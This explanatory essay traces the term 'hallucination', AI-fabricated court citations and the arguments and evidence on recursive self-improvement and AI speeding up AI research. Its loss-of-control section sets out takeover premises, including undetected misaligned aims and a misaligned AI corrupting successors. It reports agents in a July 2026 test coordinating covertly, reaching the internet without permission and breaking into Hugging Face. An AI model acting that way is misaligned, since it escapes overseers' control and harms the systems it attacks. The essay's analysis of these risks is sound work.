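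The word's main meaning changed when researchers applied it to tasks in which nobody wanted invention. A program that enlarges a blurred face is meant to fill in missing detail, but a translation of a letter should contain only what the letter says. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) cites a 2017 paper on machine translation that described output as often fluent but entirely unrelated to the input. Image-captioning researchers began to use "hallucination" for objects that were mentioned in a caption but absent from the picture. In a 2018 paper on translation, researchers working with Google warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or give them "a false sense of confidence in a very incorrect translation".

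Researchers who work on faces still use "hallucination" in its useful sense, but some later accounts of computer vision leave that sense out. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) cites Maleki and colleagues for the claim that people first observed AI hallucinations as distorted or fabricated elements in generated images. But Maleki and colleagues report that computer vision researchers originally regarded hallucination as a valuable asset.

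Tait used the word 33 years before Andrej Karpathy, to whom popular accounts often trace it. In a May 2015 post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy described small neural networks that he had trained to produce text, and used "hallucinate" for the web addresses and mathematical proofs they made up. Ben Zimmer, a linguist who writes for the Wall Street Journal, pointed to this use. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, which later sold ChatGPT, but he wrote the post before the company was founded in December 2015.

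### How the word reached the public

On 10 January 2023, the New York Times explained "hallucination" to readers in an article quoted by Grammarphobia. Its example was a chatbot claiming that the frog in Mark Twain's story about a jumping frog could also talk. Others credit the Times reporter Kevin Roose with popularizing the term, but his article about an unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot appeared more than a month later, on 16 February.

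OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination from before that date outside computer science. Their search of 14 databases, which ended in October 2023, found 333 records that defined the term, from fields including medicine and law, but the definitions were inconsistent. By the end of 2023, the Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com had made "hallucinate" their word of the year. Searches for the word on Dictionary.com had risen by 46%.

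Meanwhile, a court case had given the public a memorable example. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief in New York that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated items. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers with a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, by consciously avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court, and did not penalize them simply because a machine had made a mistake.

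The case was easy to report because people could see what was wrong with citing a court decision that didn't exist, even if they knew nothing about law or language models.

### Invented cases in court

The programmer Simon Willison assumed in 2023 that the story would spread widely and "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. It did spread, but lawyers kept making the mistake. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

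Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. Willison (2025) reported in May 2025 that it held 116 cases from 12 countries. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the total as 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

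The database counts court decisions rather than sanctions, and it is not meant to cover every false citation. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, even if the court only issued a warning. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts, because there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

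Some of the apparent fall may reflect delays in finding cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has probably found more than 200 older decisions since then, and may find more from recent months. Still, a real decline is plausible, especially as more lawyers are using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the database cannot give an error rate.

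Search does not eliminate hallucination. Legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer products may do better.

Judges have made the same mistake as lawyers. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose law clerk used a generative AI tool for a temporary restraining order. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, included made-up extracts from legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical", but in October 2026 an appeals court disagreed and sent the case to another judge. A state judge in Oklahoma has admitted that a ruling he drafted with ChatGPT cited two cases that do not exist.

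### Objections to the word

In medicine, people hallucinate when they perceive something that isn't there, but a language model that invents a court case hasn't perceived anything. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports an argument by Smith and colleagues that anyone who uses the word for a model's falsehoods would have to believe that models perceive. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the metaphor encourages people to imagine a human-like mind that can lose touch with reality, and that this feeds both hype and fear.

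Smith and colleagues' argument goes too far. People can say that a computer has a virus without believing that it is alive, and "hallucinate" meant "be mistaken" before it had a medical meaning. Marwala's claim is more plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. Researchers could test it by describing the same error to two groups, as a "hallucination" to one and a "false statement" to the other, and asking both what they think the system is like.

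Østergaard and colleagues raised a different objection in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. As Maleki and colleagues summarise it, the metaphor associates faults in AI with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and so may undermine efforts to reduce stigma. The word's older history does not remove this problem, because most people now associate hallucinations with illness or drugs. How much the usage adds to stigma is unknown. If it does, "delusion" and "confabulation" are doubtful replacements, because they are clinical words too.

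The writer Naomi Klein argues that the word serves the companies that make AI. In a passage that Pearson quotes, she says the industry uses the word to describe its machines' failures while feeding "the sector's most cherished mythology", since only something like a mind can hallucinate. Marwala adds that the word shifts blame from developers to the machine and makes a predictable failure sound like a charming quirk.

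Pearson sympathises with Klein but rejects the idea that anyone coined the word for this purpose. Tait used it to criticise a program decades before there was a chatbot industry. Companies can still benefit from a word they did not invent, but it does not always excuse them. OpenAI researchers used it in the title of a paper that attributed the errors largely to the way developers train and score their models. Nor did it excuse the lawyers in *Mata*. Klein's criticism applies best to a company that says only that its chatbot "hallucinated", without explaining why its product made the error.

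The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu would replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", which they use as a technical term for statements made with indifference to the truth. "Hallucination" suggests that a model normally reports reality and occasionally fails. In their view, a model always uses the same process to produce what sounds right, whether or not it is true. Pearson agrees, and would also accept a return to the image researchers' usage, in which everything the system produces is a hallucination and some hallucinations are useful.

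This describes pretraining well but describes a finished chatbot less accurately, because developers have also trained the chatbot to give correct answers. The fact that the same process produces right and wrong answers also doesn't show that errors are normal. A weather forecaster uses the same method every day, and the bad forecasts are exceptions if there are few of them. How often a chatbot errs depends on the question. Models that seldom err on familiar facts can invent details in most of their answers about software that does not exist.

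Baker and Kanade's results also fit Pearson's argument less well than he suggests. He describes systems like theirs as indifferent to truth, but Baker and Kanade judged their program by how closely its output matched the real photographs, and it did better than the standard method. The hallucinated pixels were estimates based on limited evidence, as are many of a chatbot's answers. Such answers can be much better than chance and still contain details for which the system has no evidence.

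Critics have proposed many replacements. Maleki and colleagues favour "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them) and "hasty generalisation". Marwala suggests "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency". The main candidates each have a drawback:

| Term | What it gets right | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
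| Confabulation | Invention without intent to deceive | Also clinical, and suggests a human-like memory |
| Fabrication | The content is made up | Can suggest deliberate deceit |
| Factual error | Attributes no mental state to the model | Also covers mistakes copied from a source |
| Bullshit | Fluent text can be unconnected to the truth | Covers true statements as well as false ones |

Another problem with "confabulation" is that Kim and colleagues now use it for only one kind of hallucination. In everyday use, a plain description is often clearer than any of these terms. "ChatGPT cited a case that does not exist" gives a reader more information than "ChatGPT hallucinated" and avoids all four objections.

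### Unreliable information and misplaced trust

People fear that hallucinations will lead them to rely on something false because it looks authoritative. Obvious errors can reduce this danger. In Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023), a university teacher describes giving ChatGPT essay questions and finding invented citations in its answers. A novice might miss them but an expert would not, so the teacher regards hallucinations as a safety net.

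As models improve, people check their output less, which can let more errors through. Suppose a chatbot invents 10 of every 100 citations, and a lawyer who knows this checks them all and removes the false ones. If a better model invents only 1 in 100 and the lawyer stops checking, the court receives one false citation per 100 instead of none.

The errors that remain may also be harder to find. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A free online tool can now check whether a cited case exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. The senior British judge Lord Sales, quoted in TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, thinks the greater long-term danger is that people will gradually lose the ability to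 recognise AI's mistakes.

This differs from a fear of losing control. In the *Mata* case, ChatGPT only produced text, and the invented decisions reached the court only because two lawyers put them in a brief. The lawyers could have prevented the harm by looking the cases up. With agents, people may not get that chance, because an agent that invents the name of a software package may try to install the package before anyone checks that it exists.

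## The argument for runaway self-improvement

The fear of runaway AI is that a system might improve itself too quickly for people to correct its mistakes. By contrast, when a system hallucinates a court case, a lawyer can look the case up and take it out of the brief.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, the mathematician whose method for counting unseen facts helps to explain hallucination. During the Second World War he was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted that once people had a good enough machine they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". The fuller version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965. Its steps are:

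1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Each better machine could do the same, and the gains would not run out early.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
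6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not state step 4, but his conclusion requires it. The first two steps are a definition and an observation, and step 3 follows fairly easily. If people managed to build the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 4 and on the assumption that people can build an ultraintelligent machine at all.

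The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing step. His "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Other kinds of self-improvement do not work this way. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" for the same reason. They argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process slows the rest.

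People who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine be docile, which makes the passage read as a prediction that machines will invent everything for us. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation just before the condition, while an extract from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Bookmate includes it.

### When growth speeds up and when it fades

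A simple equation makes step 4 precise:

dI/dt = k·I^r

*I* is an AI system's ability at AI research, and dI/dt is how fast that ability is growing. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how strongly gains in ability speed up further improvement. When ability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^r. The next doubling also requires twice as large a gain in ability, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

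- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.
- If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, as in a population with constant birth and death rates.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

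The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r about 0.74 | r = 1 | r about 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes | 1.2 times as long as the last | the same time | 0.7 times as long as the last |
| Fifth doubling | 25 months | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 62 months | 12 months | 15 days |
| First ten doublings together | 26 years | 10 years | 39 months |

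In the last column, the doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.7), or 40 months, however many there are. In the first column, the total has no limit because each doubling takes longer than the last.

Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by month 40. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is still finite.

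Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two kinds of limit that would stop runaway self-improvement. One is a ceiling on ability, because any given kind of chip or algorithm has a best possible design and reasoning can't replace data that nobody has collected. The other is a minimum length for each cycle of improvement. In the example with *r* at about 1.5, the twentieth doubling would take ten hours and the thirtieth about 17 minutes, but training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Some improvements, such as changing the software around a model, are quicker, but Ord expects their gains to run out if the model itself stays the same.

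A minimum cycle length ends the acceleration, but progress can still be fast. Suppose each cycle doubles ability and no cycle can take less than a month. The first seven doublings take about 37 months, as before. After that, ability doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year, until it approaches the ceiling. Ord considers a path like this plausible, in which growth is exponential at human speed, then accelerates, then becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and finally reaches a plateau. No one knows how high the plateau would be.

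### The bottleneck objection

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 50 times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 days and is only about 4.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a fivefold gain.

The slow 20% could be several things. Anthropic expects human review to hold up AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It also says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. The economist Charles Jones calls such steps "weak links", and argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

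The usual reply is that AI may take over the slow part too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how quickly this could happen from models' time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. In the example, the 20 days of human work would fall to 8 after one doubling and 3.2 after two, and the project would run about 10 and then 19 times as fast as at the start. With no human work left, it would run 50 times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the automated work.

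This is a good reply if the remaining work is like the work already automated. Tadepalli's 60% is based on 96 software and research tasks and on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Choosing a research question may be hard for AI for reasons other than the time it takes. And if some of the 20 days are spent waiting for a training run, replacing people with AI will not shorten the run.

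Anthropic also replies that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people could spend all their time setting directions, and each could steer far more work. That would support a large speed-up but not a runaway one, because the project can never go more than five times as fast while the human part still takes 20 of the original 100 days.

### One project or the whole economy

If AI research does accelerate, the speedup might happen in one place or across many companies at once. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued about this on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in ability.

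Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of others. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also argued that information leaks between competitors, so the leaders in farming and industry never pulled as far ahead as the earliest forms of life did.

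Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world but Engelbart's computer tools didn't let him do the same. A computer mouse makes a programmer's work easier without changing the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning can use that better reasoning to make the next improvement.

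Some positions fall in between. In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be far faster than any growth in economic history; Hanson put the world economy's doubling time in 2008 at about 15 years.

So far, events fit Hanson's picture better. Several companies have models of similar ability, and Anthropic says that most progress in AI is incremental, with "eureka" moments years apart. But if AI does the incremental work, a single company might no longer need a large outside community. Leading developers currently employ thousands of people, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one such company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level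 AI cost no more to run than today's models.

A leading project's advantage also depends on how fast AI improves. A four-month lead makes its model 26% more able than a rival's if ability doubles every year, but 16 times as able if ability doubles every month. One project could therefore come to dominate its close competitors even if none of them fell more months behind.

### Models of a software-only explosion

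Recent models focus on software, because a company can put a better program to work almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. The models also need a measure of progress, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord cites chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Many of the models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, or how much work AI can do on a fixed stock of computers. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

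Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, suppose that AI has taken over all AI research and ask whether the growing workforce would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, they find that doubling research labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, while doubling software quality makes new ideas about twice as hard to find. The net effect is that progress becomes 1.31 times as fast with each doubling of software quality, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then after nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

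The economists' papers use *r* for a slightly different quantity from the exponent in the growth equation. Theirs is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates above 1 and fades below 1 in both cases. Tadepalli compares several estimates:

| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
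| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI systems, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The estimates may also credit software with gains that depended on more chips, because researchers' computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Another weakness is that some estimates measure research effort by counting published authors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence inconclusive and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

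The 17-month figure depends on another questionable number. Economists normally assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate each other's work, but Chan and colleagues' average implies that it makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the speed and *r* stayed at 1.39, progress would still accelerate, but it would take about two years to become ten times as fast.

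Tadepalli objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires efficiency to grow fast enough to supply more and more AI labour, and capability to grow fast enough to keep shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Neither can make up for the other, as in the 100-day project, where full automation without faster AI gives at most a 50-fold gain.

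He estimates that capability is probably growing fast enough, but that efficiency is borderline. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. In simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, capability met its requirement 85% of the time, efficiency 56%, and both together 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, either of which could stop an explosion that the model allows. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

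### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's definition of RSI requires full autonomy, while others count any AI contribution. There are further definitions between the two. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the disagreement so confusing that two of its researchers and their co-authors avoided RSI as a technical term. The main versions are:

| What RSI requires | Has it begun? |
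|---|---|
| AI helps to build AI | Yes, years ago |
| Each improved system helps to make further improvements, so the gains compound | Yes, at least in part |
| The feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or computers | Not by a September 2026 estimate |
| AI designs and develops its successor with no human involvement | No |

Willison (2026) uses the first definition, "when AI systems help train their successors". Ord's definition is similarly broad and includes cases where people do almost all the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses the second and describes the process as "now emerging in tangible ways" at leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues call the third "self-sustaining acceleration" and estimate that AI's current contribution to research productivity is about three-fifths of what this would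 require. The fourth is Anthropic's. OpenAI does not meet it either, because its staff still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system, according to Fortune (2026).

All these statements can be true of the same company at once. A headline that RSI "has begun" may mean only that programmers use a chatbot, but readers who know the fourth definition will take it to mean that people are no longer involved. With some claims, it is hard to tell which definition applies. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected the current speed of progress could be "sustained into recursive self-improvement", with systems that "increasingly drive their own development". "Increasingly" suggests that self-improvement is a matter of degree, but "into" suggests a threshold that has not yet been reached.

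The fourth definition is also separate from the third. An AI could design its successor without any help and still make smaller gains each time, like the program that speeds up its own code. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though people always keep some of the work. A company could therefore have an intelligence explosion before reaching full autonomy, or reach full autonomy without one. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for ability that reaches infinity in finite time, which physical limits all but rule out. Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances within months or less, which could still happen within those limits.

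In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio argues that what counts as the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, which could be the model alone, the model with its tools and tests, or the whole company. Yampolskiy had raised a version of this question in 2015. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" because, if each generation replaces most of the code, the improved system is not the one that made the improvements.

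Salvaggio's main concern is what signal would show that the system has improved. He quotes a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, 2026), which describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". An automatic test can supply that signal for code, but not for the choice of a research direction. He also doubts that many copies of one model can provide enough variety, and compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise.

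The growth equation works equally well for a company of people and machines, so a runaway process does not need a self. But Salvaggio is right that it needs a reliable way to tell better from worse. Jonathan Zittrain suggested in the Harvard Gazette that each AI might also have to refine the definition of "better" for the next. After several generations, the systems could be very good by a standard that nobody chose.

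### From speed to loss of control

Fast improvement does not in itself mean that people lose control. A chess program whose rating rose every hour would still only play chess. Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden leap, made a related point in the 2008 debate. When Hanson treated dominance by one competitor as "unfriendly", he replied that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. To get from speed to loss of control, the argument needs at least three more premises:

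1. Some generation of AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend.
2. People and their monitoring systems do not discover this in time.
3. The AI has enough ability and access to resources that people can't stop or correct it afterwards.

The conclusion that humans would go extinct needs a fourth premise, that carrying out those aims is incompatible with people's survival. Like the paperclip maximiser, the system need not be hostile to people. Zittrain describes the worry as one about systems with inscrutable projects of their own "for which we might be in the way".

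The first premise is about alignment, and it can be true without any acceleration. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents, which were not building their successors, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can exceed the limits set for them, but not that a self-improving system would escape permanently.

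Speed matters most for the second and third premises. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones, and a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to find and fix problems.

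Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices. Over 30 generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is 45%, whether they take 30 years at one a year or two and a half years at one a month. Faster development would change that total only if it changed the risk per generation, and people disagree about whether it would raise or lower that risk. Hurried developers might check less, which would raise it. But AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and if better checks cut the risk to 0.1% per generation, the total would be only 3%.

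The third premise is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues note that AI might far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it did so generally, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments and supplies of specialised materials. Zittrain reports a more basic objection from sceptics, that the argument assumes its conclusion if superintelligence is "by definition" able to outwit people.

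In his 1959 lecture, Good said that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He later hoped that the machine would tell people how to control it, but they could rely on its advice only if it was already docile or if they could check the advice themselves.

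## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The growth model leaves open whether each gain in AI research makes the next come faster. By late 2026, companies and outside researchers had published several measurements that bear on this, and code was the easiest thing to count.

### Why code is a poor measure

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In June the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These percentages do not measure speed. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 while Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90%, whether or not the added lines are useful.

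The volume of code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Its filing for the third quarter put code volume at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ a little, but nobody suggests that research became five times as fast from one quarter to the next. Working code may also not be good enough to use. One of METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automatic test.

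Coding is also only part of research. Suppose it takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output, and the researcher could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so either they are using code in place of other work, for instance by trying an idea instead of debating it, or much of the code is worth less than before.

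Using standard economic models, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, finds that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one common model, coding and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other. Output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reader replied that AI let them test more product ideas but that they found good ones about as often as before.

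Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This comes closer to measuring research, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and the figure is also a share of work rather than a speed. If Claude had taken over 26% of the old workload and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other 74% could add much more speed.

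A better measure would be how long a company takes to improve its models by a fixed amount, compared with how long it used to take, after allowing for growth in computing power. Researchers would ideally measure how much of the change AI caused by giving AI to some teams at random and withholding it from others. METR (2026) tried this with open-source programmers, randomizing individual tasks instead of teams. Among 47 newly recruited developers, it estimated a difference of only 4%, too small to distinguish from no effect. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding up programmers by late 2025, and that the experiment missed much of the gain because the developers and tasks that benefited most were often not in it.

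Asking people how much AI speeds up their work is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people may use AI to quickly do tasks that were previously not worth doing. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

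### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure how quickly its models were improving. They held about 15 interviews and examined the company's data on headcount, training compute (the computing power used to train models) and scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

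The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. The estimates below compare growth in such scores since October 2025 with earlier growth.

| Estimate | Growth compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, before METR added newer unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
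| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

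METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out one other explanation, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures at about the time that developers introduced reasoning models. A new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

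Readers cannot check the attribution of the speed-up to AI because most of the evidence for it is secret. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

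That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

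*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of progress implies that AI is helping the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only methods have sped up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
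2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power has not changed, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is about tenfold.

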